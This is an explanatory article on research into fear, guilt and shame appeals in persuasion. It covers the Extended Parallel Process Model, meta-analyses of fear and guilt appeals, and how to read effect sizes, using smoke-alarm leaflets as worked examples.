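# Fear, guilt and shame appeals in research on persuasion and manipulation

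## What emotional appeals are and how researchers study them

An emotional appeal is a message, or part of one, designed to persuade people by arousing a particular emotion. Health campaigns, charities, advertisers, politicians and parents all use them. Fear has drawn the most research, going back at least to the early 1950s, while guilt and shame have drawn much less.

A fire service that wants parents to test their smoke alarms could write the same request in three ways:

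- **Fear:** "Smoke can fill a bedroom while you sleep. A working alarm gives you time to get out. Test yours tonight."
- **Guilt:** "You haven't tested the alarm since you moved in, and your children sleep under it. You can put that right tonight."
- **Shame:** "What sort of parent lets a child sleep under a dead alarm? Decent parents test theirs."

The first version is a fear appeal, which stresses a danger to the reader and offers an action that averts it. Rose (2025), in *Specific Emotions*, part of a communication textbook, summarizes the form as a template: do (or don't do) X, because Y is dangerous. The second is a guilt appeal, which presents something the reader did or failed to do as a wrong that they can put right. The third is a shame appeal, which presents the reader as a bad or inadequate person and testing the alarm as a way to stop being one. Rose points out that old advertisements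 for mouthwash and similar products work like this, by telling people that a bodily flaw makes them unlovable until they buy the remedy.

### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasion is deliberately changing someone's mind by communicating with them, in circumstances that leave them some freedom. Manipulation is influence that works by impairing or bypassing a person's judgement. Deception is deliberately giving someone a false belief. Coercion is forcing a choice with a threat or inducement that the person cannot realistically resist.

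Writers disagree about whether manipulation is a form of persuasion. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, the philosopher McKenna (2025) borrows a definition of persuasion much like the one above and takes its freedom condition to exclude manipulation, so manipulating someone does not count as persuading them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) instead treats persuasion as covering both manipulation and rational persuasion, which gives people relevant reasons and evidence and leaves them free to weigh these. The paper acknowledges that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and shame a client about their body in the same conversation.

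Whether fear and guilt appeals are manipulative is disputed. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists guilt trips and deliberately heightened fears among the everyday tactics that one could reasonably call manipulation. It also allows that making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulation.

### From judgement to emotion to action

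Most researchers on emotional appeals start from appraisal, the judgement about a situation that gives rise to an emotion. People appraise events, often very quickly, by what the events mean for their goals and well-being. The rest of the emotion then follows: a feeling, bodily changes, an expression, and an action tendency, which is a readiness to respond in a particular way.

Dillard and Nabi (2006), in *The Persuasive Influence of Emotion in Cancer Prevention and Detection Messages*, link emotions to the judgements that prompt them. Fear follows from the judgement that serious harm is likely, and guilt from the judgement that one has broken an accepted norm. People who feel afraid look for protection, while people who feel guilty look for a way to make amends. On this account, a message should include information that prompts the judgement, followed by an action that deals with the problem.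 Dillard and Nabi had good evidence for the second step only in the case of fear, and they extrapolated from theory for guilt.

Shame is hard to distinguish from guilt because the same event can produce either. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday may think "I did a bad thing", which is guilt, or "I am a bad friend", which is shame. *The Influence of Negative Feedback and Social Rank*, a study of children, traces this distinction to the work of Lewis. According to the study, guilt typically makes people want to undo what they did, while shame typically makes them want to escape or disappear.

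These pairings are only tendencies. Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, reviewed evidence that ashamed people often try to restore their self-image, by practising a skill or redoing a task, and withdraw when that looks too difficult. Guilty people sometimes punish themselves or play down the harm they did. Miceli and Castelfranchi also criticised a widely used questionnaire, the Test of Self-Conscious Affect, because its guilt items combine criticism of a specific act with a tendency to make amends, while its shame items combine criticism of the whole self with a tendency to withdraw. Researchers who use it to show that guilt-prone people make amends are therefore relying on a measure that already partly defines guilt that way.

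Writers of messages also have limited control over which judgement their audiences make. Dillard and Nabi showed 238 students an anti-smoking film in which a former tobacco lobbyist, dying of cancer, admits that he lied to the public. The students rated their feelings from 0 (none) to 4 (a great deal). Sadness was highest at 1.40, followed by anger at 1.10 and fear at 1.04. In an earlier study of 31 AIDS-prevention advertisements, all designed as fear appeals, 30 changed more than one emotion and about a third failed to arouse fear.

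### What makes a message a fear appeal

O'Keefe (2003) argued in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks* that those failed advertisements should count as fear appeals, because researchers should define a message by its own features and never by its effect on an audience.

His argument begins with a simpler case. Suppose a researcher tests whether long messages persuade better than short ones by writing one of each, and then asks participants how long their message seemed. If the participants noticed no difference, nobody would conclude that the researcher had miscounted the words. The participants' impressions are worth knowing, but they don't determine how long a message is.

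Many studies of fear have instead defined a strong fear appeal as a message that arouses more fear than a weak one, so researchers had to measure fear to find out which kind they had written. If the fire service sends the fear version of the smoke alarm leaflet to 200 households and nobody feels afraid, then by this definition the leaflet was not a fear appeal, and the result cannot count as a fear appeal that failed. No result could count as one, because the definition makes "fear appeals frighten people" true whatever happens. If the definition concerns content, the leaflet was a fear appeal because it stressed a danger to the reader, and the result is evidence that this wording doesn't frighten people.

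The definition also matters to people who want to write such messages. O'Keefe observed that researchers who define fear appeals by the fear they arouse can advise a campaign to frighten its audience, but must add that "we don't know what sort of message does that". People who count appeals in existing text can only use a definition based on content, because nobody has measured what the readers felt.

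O'Keefe wanted researchers to keep measuring feelings, but to treat them as a possible intermediate step in persuasion, in which the message arouses a feeling and the feeling changes the person's mind. Most research on guilt appeals had not examined the second part of this process. A typical study compared a high-guilt message with a low-guilt one, confirmed that the first aroused more guilt, and then compared how well the two persuaded. Researchers recorded both guilt and persuasion for each participant but commonly did not report whether participants who felt guiltier were more persuaded. Without that information, it is hard to interpret a high-guilt message's failure to persuade, because messages meant to arouse guilt often arouse anger as well.

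O'Keefe acknowledged a difficulty with his position, which is that the features of a message are not fully separable from its readers' responses. Even what a message means depends partly on who reads it. The guilt version of the leaflet refers to a lapse, but a parent who tested the alarm yesterday has no lapse to regret. A content-based definition therefore still has to assume some intended reader, though it leaves open whether the appeal works.

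### The standard experiment

To test whether an appeal works, researchers usually assign people at random to two groups. One group receives the appeal, the other receives a comparison message or no message, and both then answer the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference, called the persuasive effect, to the message.

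When an experiment compares people who read a message with people who read nothing, the difference between the groups reflects the whole message, including any plain information in it. If the comparison group read a milder version instead, the difference reflects only the extra fear or guilt content. Many fear experiments use a milder version, so a small difference in one of them does not mean that the message as a whole had little effect.

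Researchers can learn something about feelings without a comparison group, but they can't learn how persuasive a message is. The students in Dillard and Nabi's study all watched the same film. Those who felt more surprise and sadness judged it more effective, while fear and anger had no detectable relationship with judged effectiveness or intentions. Measuring how much the film changed anyone's view of smoking would require a group that had not seen it.

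Researchers also have to choose what to measure:

- An **attitude** is a general evaluation, favourable or unfavourable. A parent may come to think that testing alarms is worth the trouble.
- An **intention** is a plan to act. Dillard and Nabi measured it by asking students how far they agreed with three statements, such as that they planned to act in line with the message.
- **Behaviour** is what people go on to do, such as pressing the test button.

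A message can change people's attitudes without changing their behaviour. Researchers can easily record attitudes and intentions at the end of a session, but measuring behaviour usually takes a follow-up visit or some kind of record. Ratings of how effective a message seems are opinions about the message, and may not match its effect on the person giving them.

### How to read an effect size

One study may score intentions from 1 to 5 and another from 0 to 100. To compare them, researchers convert each result into a standardised effect size. The most common is Cohen's *d*:

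*d* = (average of the message group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their group's average. Suppose parents who read the leaflet average 54 out of 100 on intention to test their alarm, parents who didn't average 50, and the standard deviation is 20. The difference is 4 points, so *d* is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2. Some studies report Hedges' *g*, which is nearly the same number with a correction for small samples.

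A *d* of 0.2 means little to most people, so statisticians also express it as a probability of superiority, the chance that a randomly chosen person from the message group scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group. The formula is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ gives the share of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution that lies below a given point. A *d* of 0.2 gives 0.556, so the person from the message group scores higher about 56 times in 100. With no effect, the figure would be 50. A *d* of 0.5 gives about 64, and 0.8 gives about 71.

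Researchers conventionally call these three values small, medium and large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, called the labels arbitrary and advised judging an effect by its practical consequences and by comparison with others in the same field. An intervention that reliably reduced suicides with a *d* of only 0.1 would matter a great deal. As a rough yardstick, Kim, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Putting scientific results in perspective*, cite a median of 0.25 across a sample of psychology studies. In their experiments, with nearly 5,000 participants, people who saw only the difference between two averages tended to overestimate how well a treatment worked. Also showing them the probability of superiority substantially reduced the error.

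The "56 times in 100" figure compares two different people, one from each group. It is easy to misread as the share of people whom the message persuaded, which it doesn't measure. If the leaflet raised every parent's score by exactly 4 points, the figure would still be 56, even though the leaflet had moved all of them. *Confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, documents how often researchers misuse the measure. The conversion from *d* also assumes that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. In *Not normal* (2026), Perugini, Calignano and Pastore ran simulations that broke those assumptions and found that the converted figure could be badly off even where *d* was accurate.

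A correlation, written *r*, is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measurements rise and fall together. In one study that Dillard and Nabi cite, people who knew more about diabetes tended to feel slightly less fear at a message about it (*r* = −0.13). Heterogeneity is how much the true effect varies from one study to the next, apart from differences due to chance. When it is high, an average *d* of 0.2 may combine some messages that persuade well with others that do nothing or backfire.

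## How fear appeals work and how well they persuade

The fire service's fear leaflet has three sentences: "Smoke can fill a bedroom while you sleep. A working alarm gives you time to get out. Test yours tonight." Whether it persuades depends on four judgements that its readers make:

- Severity is how bad the harm would be. The leaflet leaves readers to work this out. Adding "Smoke can kill a sleeping child" would press the point.
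- Susceptibility is how likely the harm is to strike this particular reader. "While you sleep" hints at it, since everyone sleeps.
- Response efficacy is whether the recommended action works. The second sentence covers this.
- Self-efficacy is whether the reader can carry the action out. Nothing in the leaflet covers it, though "Just hold the button for three seconds" would.

Severity and susceptibility together make up perceived threat. Response efficacy and self-efficacy together make up efficacy.

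A writer can raise or lower perceived susceptibility and perceived severity separately, sometimes without changing the main facts. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) quotes messages from a study of breast cancer education. Both versions stated that one woman in fourteen develops the disease, but only the high-susceptibility version added "You also run that risk!" The researchers made breast cancer seem more severe by comparing it with cancer of the uterus, from which most patients recover, and less severe by comparing it with lung cancer, which kills most patients.

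Writers can also undermine efficacy. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) describes an HIV experiment in which some participants read that condoms prevent infection, while others read that infection is possible even with a condom. Efficacy statements in a message are separate from what readers already believe. A parent who has tested alarms for years feels able to do so whether or not the leaflet mentions the button.

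### The dental hygiene lectures and the inverted U

The best-known early experiment on fear appeals suggested that more frightening messages persuade less. Janis and Feshbach (1953), in *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*, divided about 200 first-year students at a Connecticut high school into four groups of about 50. Three groups heard a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene. All three lectures gave the same advice on brushing but differed in how much they dwelt on decay, infection and pain. The strongest version mentioned consequences as grave as blindness. The fourth group heard a lecture about the human eye.

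Janis and Feshbach asked the students about their dental habits a week before the lectures and again a week after. For each group, they took the percentage of students whose habits had moved towards the advice and subtracted the percentage whose habits had moved away from it. The difference was 36 points for the mildest lecture, 22 for the moderate one, 8 for the strongest and zero for the group that heard about the eye.

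Janis explained such results by treating fear as a drive, an unpleasant state that people want to end. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* sets out his reasoning. If a recommendation promises to relieve the fear, that relief rewards people for accepting the recommendation, so some fear helps persuasion. But very high tension motivates people to ignore the danger. Persuasion on this account rises with fear up to a peak and then falls, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

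Persuasion fell at each step from the mildest dental lecture to the strongest, so the results fit this curve only if we assume that even the mildest lecture had already reached or passed the peak. Researchers can make almost any result fit the curve if they decide where each message sits on it after seeing the results.

A fairer test needs at least three levels of fear within the same experiment, so that "moderate" has a definite meaning. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples that met this condition. The strongest messages persuaded about as well as the moderate ones (*d* = −0.05, 95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). The researchers suggest that the effect of fear content may level off, so that adding more neither helps nor harms. But the confidence interval is wide, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

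The inverted U has since reappeared in a different form. Bigsby and Albarracín point to newer studies that found a curved relationship between fear and persuasion by tracking fear within each person, instead of comparing people who saw different messages. In one study of meningitis vaccination, fear that rose and then fell predicted whether people intended to check their vaccination status and whether they did. A message may therefore work best when it arouses fear and then relieves it. Janis's claim, by contrast, concerned how frightening a message should be overall.

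Dental hygiene has remained an unpromising topic for fear appeals. Across 14 samples, Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of only 0.06, which could easily be due to chance.

### Danger control and fear control

Later theories replaced a single quantity of fear with the four judgements. In 1975 the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory, in which people decide whether to protect themselves by making two comparisons. *When information security depends on font size*, a study of computer warnings, describes the current version. People weigh the threat, and the fear it arouses, against the rewards of carrying on as before. They also weigh response efficacy and self-efficacy against the drawbacks of acting. A parent may accept that fires are dangerous and alarms work, yet put off testing an alarm because the noise would wake the baby.

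The communication researcher Kim Witte wanted to explain why fear appeals fail as well as why they succeed. Her Extended Parallel Process Model, published in 1992, combines the judgements Rogers described with Howard Leventhal's earlier distinction between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it.

A reader first appraises the threat. If it seems trivial or remote, she pays no further attention and the leaflet has no effect. If it seems serious and likely, she becomes afraid, and the fear leads her to appraise the remedy. If she believes that testing the alarm is effective and that she can do it, she responds to the danger by testing the alarm, which Witte calls danger control.

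When she doubts the remedy or her ability to use it, she has no obvious way to reduce the danger, but she can still reduce her fear. She may put the leaflet in a drawer, tell herself that fires happen to other people, or decide that the fire service exaggerates. Witte calls this fear control, and it can include reactance, or anger at being pushed. People respond more strongly when they perceive a greater threat, and efficacy determines whether they act or defend themselves.

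Witte and colleagues later turned the model into a questionnaire, the Risk Behavior Diagnosis Scale (1996). People rate twelve statements, three for each judgement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Subtracting total threat from total efficacy gives a score that predicts danger control if it is positive and fear control if it is negative.

Suppose that Maria and Tom read the same leaflet and find it equally frightening. Tom's smoke alarm, however, hangs above a stairwell where he can't reach it, and he suspects that it is too old to work.

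| Reader | Severity | Susceptibility | Response efficacy | Self-efficacy | Efficacy minus threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 28 − 24 = +4 |
| Tom | 14 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 − 24 = −9 |

The model predicts that Maria will test her alarm and that Tom will find a reason to stop thinking about it. A more frightening leaflet would lower Tom's score further, to −13 if it raised his total threat from 24 to 28. An offer to send a firefighter with a ladder might raise his self-efficacy from 5 to 14 and his score to zero. If the firefighter also offered to replace the old alarm, Tom's belief in the remedy would rise too, and his score would become positive.

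Subtracting threat from efficacy can mislead. A neighbour in a new flat with sprinklers might score 15 for threat and 28 for efficacy, giving +13, well above Maria's score. But the model predicts that she will ignore the leaflet because she feels in no danger. Anyone using the scale therefore has to look at the threat total before interpreting the difference. The calculation also assumes that one point of efficacy exactly offsets one point of threat, which the theory gives no particular reason to expect.

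Early evidence supported the broad pattern. In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), Witte and Mike Allen combined results from many experiments. Strong fear appeals appeared to produce the most behaviour change when paired with high-efficacy messages, and they produced the most defensive responses when paired with low-efficacy messages. Bigsby and Albarracín later noted two weaknesses in the analysis. A "high-efficacy" message could cover response efficacy, self-efficacy or both, and Witte and Allen tested the combination of threat and efficacy with a standard statistical method instead of one designed for meta-analysis.

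### How much fear appeals persuade

Research has reported positive average effects of fear appeals since at least Boster and Mongeau's *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages* (1984). The meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues is much larger than earlier ones, covering 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared a group that saw a fear appeal with a group that saw a milder message, a neutral one or nothing. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one score per sample.

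The average effect was *d* = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), which corresponds to a probability of superiority of about 58%.

In PsyPost's *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all*, Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, called the effect small and warned against treating fear appeals as a panacea. She also said that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change", which is hard to reconcile with the average effect, a *d* of 0.29. By the conversion formula used in the meta-analysis, an effect of that size multiplies the odds of change by about 1.7, and the probability by less.

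Tannenbaum and colleagues then compared groups of studies to see which features went with larger effects:

| Comparison | Average *d* (number of samples) |
|---|---|
| Message included an efficacy statement, or did not | 0.43 (92), 0.21 (154) |
| Message stressed severity and susceptibility, or neither | 0.39 (78), 0.12 (17) |
| Message stressed susceptibility only, or severity only | 0.43 (20), 0.23 (125) |
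| Advised action was one-time, or repeated | 0.43 (82), 0.21 (166) |
| Advised action detected a problem, or prevented one or promoted health | 0.35 (40), 0.27 (208) |
| Country was collectivist, or individualist | 0.47 (29), 0.26 (219) |
| Audience had not yet adopted the behaviour, or already had | 0.30 (150), 0.34 (30) |

The clearest differences were that messages tended to do better when they included efficacy statements and when they asked for a one-time action, such as getting a vaccination, rather than a repeated one, such as exercising every week. The effect size also rose by about 0.03 for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of women in the sample. Mentioning death made no consistent difference, and neither did the delay before researchers measured the outcome.

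Messages that stressed only severity improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was uncertain. Messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility improved all three. This may be because people can agree that a disease is terrible without thinking that they will catch it.

These comparisons need some caution because studies were not randomly assigned to recommend one-time or repeated actions, so the two sets may differ in other ways. Tannenbaum and colleagues also treated two groups as equal whenever their confidence intervals overlapped, but groups with overlapping intervals can still differ. For example, the gap between collectivist and individualist countries was almost as large as the gap for efficacy statements, and the intervals overlapped largely because only 29 samples came from collectivist countries.

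Only 71 of the 248 studies measured fear. In those 71, fear appeals had a large average effect on reported fear (*d* = 1.00). But, as with guilt appeals, researchers seldom tested whether the people who felt the emotion most were the ones who changed. The average of 0.29 therefore measures the effect of frightening content, and disgust or anger, rather than fear, could account for some of that effect.

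A message can also frighten people without doing much to persuade them. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013), a meta-analysis of 13 experiments on road safety, found that threatening messages greatly increased reported fear (*r* = 0.64). But across the 27 driving samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, the average persuasive effect was only 0.11, and the confidence interval included zero.

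### The dispute over backfire

Tannenbaum and colleagues reported finding no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, meaning that no category of studies had an average effect reliably below zero. The lowest average was −0.11, from 18 samples in which the message mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as tanning. The confidence interval ran from −0.41 to 0.18, so the true average effect could have been a backfire or a small benefit.

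Effects varied far more between individual samples than between categories. Dozens of samples showed negative effects, and the results ranged from −1.57, among 52 smokers in a 1966 study, to 3.01 in a study of vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV). Small samples produce some extreme results by chance, but Tannenbaum and colleagues estimated that about 85% of the variation reflected real differences between studies. If the true effects follow a bell curve, their figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 around the average of 0.29, and about a quarter of the fear appeals would have done worse than the comparison condition. This estimate is rough, and flaws in individual studies would inflate it. Many individual messages could therefore backfire even though no category reliably does.

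Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) had reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Threatening communication*. To test the prediction that threat works only when efficacy is high, they kept only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behaviour, which left six studies. More threatening messages changed behaviour when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31) but had no reliable effect when it was low.

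The two meta-analyses reach different conclusions largely because they included different studies. Tannenbaum and colleagues included experiments that measured only attitudes or intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour, and experiments that never varied efficacy. This gave them far more data, but much of it cannot be used to test the prediction that interested Peters and colleagues.

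Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals without efficacy statements still had an average effect of 0.21, and took this as evidence against the idea that such messages backfire. But a message without an efficacy statement may reach people who already know what to do and feel able to do it. In Witte's model, these people have high efficacy, so the message should work on them. The finding shows that a writer can often leave out reassurance, but not what happens to frightened people who believe they are helpless.

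Experiments that compared low-efficacy and high-efficacy versions of the same fear appeal come closer to answering that question, and Tannenbaum and colleagues' data include several. In an anti-smoking study with about 280 people in each comparison, the threat had no effect without an efficacy message (*d* = −0.01) and a large effect with one (0.81). In a study that urged people with bulimia to seek help, the corresponding effects were −0.60 and 1.40, although each figure comes from only 22 people. Other experiments didn't show this benefit from an efficacy message. In one on tetanus vaccination, the effects were 0.59 and 0.52, and in one on exercise, the fear appeal did slightly better with no efficacy message (1.42) than with a full one (1.22).

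In some of these studies, the low-efficacy messages also discouraged people as well as omitting reassurance. The bulimia message included the sentence "I know it's not going to be easy for you." The discouragement itself could explain a poor result, and few real campaigns would deliberately discourage the people they want to help.

Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) revived the dispute in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, writing that the case for frightening people is "only true under specific, rare circumstances". Seven published commentaries followed. One of them, *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, identifies two main claims behind the case against fear appeals. The first is that no convincing experiment shows that they change health behaviour without high self-efficacy, and the second is that smokers have little confidence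 that they can quit. Defenders of fear appeals replied by citing a trial in which pictorial warnings on cigarette packs increased attempts to quit, although the warnings did not address self-efficacy.

Both sides came to agree that threatening messages have at best small effects on people with low efficacy, unless something also raises their efficacy. They still disagreed about whether the messages harm those people and whether fear is worth using when other methods might work better. Health organisations are similarly divided. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* contrasts the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which favours fear appeals, with the Drug Free Action Alliance, which considers them ineffective.

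Intuition is a poor guide to how people respond to fear appeals. *Reactions to threatening health messages* describes earlier experiments in which people who read highly threatening booklets rated them less favourably, and came away with a lower sense of risk, than people who read milder ones. Other participants, asked to predict these results, correctly expected the threatening booklets to cause more anxiety, but wrongly expected them to be better liked and to raise readers' sense of risk.

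Bigsby and Albarracín tried to settle the role of efficacy by coding each kind of efficacy separately. They analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and counted only intentions and behaviour as outcomes. The average effect was 0.31, close to the earlier figure, but this is barely an independent confirmation because they started from the list of studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues compiled, their own search added only 15 comparisons, and Albarracín worked on both projects.

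Bigsby and Albarracín's new finding was that fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when they presented the recommended action as effective, compared with 0.18 when they didn't address its effectiveness. Assuring people that they could carry out the action (self-efficacy) made no detectable difference. This conflicts with Witte's model, which requires people to believe both that the action works and that they can do it. It also conflicts with *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a review by critics of fear appeals, which concluded that self-efficacy matters most. Only one experiment in Bigsby and Albarracín's data varied self-efficacy on its own, so they could not test its effect much further. The assurances may also have been too weak to change people's beliefs about what they could do.

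They also looked at fear appeals that discouraged their readers. Messages that cast doubt on the recommended action still had a positive average effect (0.23, from 17 comparisons). Messages that described the action as difficult had an average effect of 0.09, from 10 comparisons, and the confidence interval included zero. Neither result suggests that these messages generally backfire, but so few comparisons could easily miss such an effect.

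A smaller analysis by Bigsby and Albarracín may be more useful to people who write such messages. It covered 19 comparisons in which everyone saw a strong fear appeal and only the efficacy information varied. Positive efficacy information had an average effect of 0.79, more than twice that of the fear appeals themselves. This figure is probably inflated because some of the comparison messages discouraged readers. Even so, what frightened people read about the remedy appears to matter a great deal.

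### Intentions and vaccinations

Most fear appeals aim to change what people do, but vaccination researchers rarely measure behavior. Limbu and Huhmann (2024), in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, reviewed 54 articles, most of them about COVID-19. Only one measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, people saw a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and the fear appeal made no difference to how many had the injection.

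Many more studies measured intentions, with mixed results. Of these 38 studies, 18 found that fear appeals significantly increased the intention to get vaccinated, and four found a negligible or negative effect. Increases were more common in studies of Chinese participants (87.5%) than in studies of Americans (33.3%). They were somewhat less common for COVID-19 vaccines than for others, but that difference could be due to chance.

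Counting significant results can make a small effect look like no effect. If a fear appeal has a true effect of 0.2, an experiment with 100 people in each group will fail to detect it about 70% of the time. Many of the vaccination studies also compared a message about the harm of staying unvaccinated with one about the benefits of vaccination, so both messages may have persuaded people even when neither did better than the other.

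A frightening message occasionally changes a belief that its writers did not intend to change. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which images of sick children, meant to show the danger of going unvaccinated, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Witte's model doesn't obviously predict this, since the participants did more than avoid the message. The images may have made any harm to children easier to imagine, including harm from a vaccine.

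The overall average is limited evidence of how much fear appeals change behaviour, because people do not always act on their intentions. Limbu and Huhmann cite earlier research in which even a moderate-to-large change in intentions led to only a small-to-moderate change in behaviour. A fear appeal with an effect size of 0.29 on intentions would probably have a smaller effect on behaviour.

### When the sender offers the only remedy

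All four judgements in Witte's model are beliefs, so a person who wrongly believes in a danger and a remedy should act just as readily as one who is right about both. *Appeal to fear in health care* illustrates this with two warnings of the same form. One urges people to stop smoking because smoking kills, and the other urges parents not to vaccinate their children, falsely claiming that vaccines cause autism.

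Under the model, a sender could also steer frightened people towards one remedy among several. Suppose a company that sells monitored fire alarms writes to Maria: "Ordinary alarms fail when families need them most. Our system watches over you all night. Sign up in two minutes." Her total threat stays at 24, but her belief that an ordinary alarm works falls from 14 to 5, so her score for testing her own alarm drops from +4 to −5. If she gives the company's system 14 for response efficacy and 13 for self-efficacy, its score is +3, and the model now predicts that she will sign up. She may feel she has dealt sensibly with a danger, although a free test of her own alarm might have protected her just as well.

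The results on efficacy suggest that this could work, since belief in the remedy made so much difference. Signing up is also a one-time action, and fear appeals had larger effects on actions of that kind. Exaggerating the threat without offering an easy way out may push people into denial, so a calculating sender has good reason to make the remedy simple. Whether it is wrong to influence someone like this depends partly on whether the danger is real and what the sender has left out.

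There is little direct evidence about fear appeals from senders with something to gain. Many of the fear appeals tested are public service announcements, and about 80% of those in Bigsby and Albarracín's data concern health. Tannenbaum and colleagues could not test whether the source of a message matters because most studies gave too little detail about it. They suspected that people would respond better to a respected institution or a friend than to a company. If so, the average effect of 0.29 may overstate what the same words would achieve in an advertisement.

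## How guilt and shame appeals work and why they differ

A fear appeal usually describes a danger to the reader, while a guilt appeal often describes harm to someone else. The fire service's guilt leaflet first reminds parents that they haven't tested the alarm their children sleep under, which should make them feel guilty. It then offers a way to relieve that guilt: "You can put that right tonight."

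### The two steps of a guilt appeal

*When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) sets out a theory that readers feel guilty about a harm when they make three judgments about its cause. They have to accept responsibility, meaning that the harm came from something they did or neglected. They have to believe that they controlled the cause and could have acted otherwise. They also have to see the cause as something that can change, usually a particular act. A parent who thinks "I kept putting it off" feels guilty, while one who thinks "I'm a careless person" feels something closer to shame.

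Control and changeability are easy to confuse. Suppose a parent couldn't test the alarm last month because the landlord had locked the hallway. The locked hallway was a changeable cause because it was temporary, but the landlord controlled it, so the parent has little reason to feel guilty.

In the second step, the message offers a way to make amends, such as confessing, apologising, compensating the victim or helping in some other way. If the message names a suitable action, readers who feel guilty can take it at once. If it doesn't, they may decide that the damage is permanent and try to get rid of the guilt by avoiding or rejecting the message.

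In Witte's account of fear, frightened people who doubt the remedy defend themselves against the message. Guilt appeals are similar, but a guilty reader also has to believe that the action makes up for the harm. A donation to flood victims may do a lot of good without easing the donor's guilt about insulting a colleague.

Sellers can make people feel guilty and then offer a product as the remedy. Peng and colleagues describe an advertisement that blamed pollution on people's use of conventional printers and then presented an environmentally friendly printer as the way to put things right. Under the theory, the product doesn't have to be the best remedy available, but the reader must accept it as a remedy.

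Pushing a remedy too hard can make a guilt appeal less effective. In experiments by Graton and Ric that Peng and colleagues summarize, people who felt guilty paid more attention to subtle cues about making amends and viewed them more favourably. An explicit demand, such as a request for a donation, could make people feel coerced.

### Guilt without wrongdoing

People also feel guilty about harm they did not cause. Survivors of natural disasters, cancer and workplace layoffs can feel guilty towards those who were less lucky. A study of attitudes to the Dutch colonisation of Indonesia found that some people feel guilty about what their country did. Psychologists use the term existential guilt for the sense of having failed in one's duties to other people without committing any particular offence.

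Many charity appeals rely on this kind of guilt. A poster might read, "Amina walks two hours for water. You turned on a tap this morning." The reader didn't cause the shortage and did nothing wrong by turning on the tap, but the poster suggests that knowing about Amina and doing nothing is a failing, which a donation would correct.

Guilt is hard to tell from sympathy in such cases. One reader may donate because she feels she has neglected a duty, and another because he pities Amina. An experiment could show that the poster raises donations without showing which feeling was responsible.

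### How much guilt appeals persuade

Peng and colleagues combined 26 studies (7,512 people) that compared an attempt to arouse guilt with an emotionally neutral condition. The average effect was *g* = 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.28), or a probability of superiority of about 55%. They had removed two unusually large effects, 1.87 and 2.21, which would have raised the average to 0.24.

The average effect for fear appeals was 0.29, even though many of those experiments compared them with a milder fear message. Peng and colleagues accepted only neutral comparisons for guilt appeals, which makes an effect easier to detect. Guilt appeals still look weaker than fear appeals, although the two sets of studies also differ in their topics and outcomes.

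The figure of 0.19 combines 127 results, including 18 on how guilty people felt, which is a step towards persuasion rather than persuasion itself. The average effect was 0.46 on felt guilt, 0.29 on intentions, 0.16 on behaviour and 0.14 on attitudes. Effects on other emotions and on thoughts and beliefs averaged close to zero. The average for attitudes, intentions and behaviour alone, weighted by the number of results, is about 0.20, so including the other outcomes makes little difference to the overall figure.

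Ten of the 26 studies asked people to recall or imagine something that made them feel guilty, instead of showing them a conventional persuasive message. These ten had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.19 for the 15 studies that used messages.

#### How much the effect varies

The confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.28 describes uncertainty about the average. It doesn't show what a charity should expect from its next poster, because guilt appeals differ so much from one another. Peng and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects, written τ² (tau-squared), at 0.24. The standard deviation is the square root of this, or about 0.49. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 95% of them should fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the average:

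0.19 ± 1.96 × 0.49 = roughly −0.8 to 1.2

A randomly chosen person who saw the appeal would score higher than someone who didn't 29 times in 100 at the bottom of this range and about 80 times in 100 at the top. The same calculation implies that about 35% of guilt appeals do worse than a neutral message. The similar estimate for fear appeals in the previous section was roughly a quarter.

The true range for persuasion may be narrower because the variance includes differences between outcomes. A study that strongly increased guilt but barely changed attitudes adds to the spread even if the message was perfectly consistent. Even so, campaigners can predict very little about how their own message will do from an average of 0.19.

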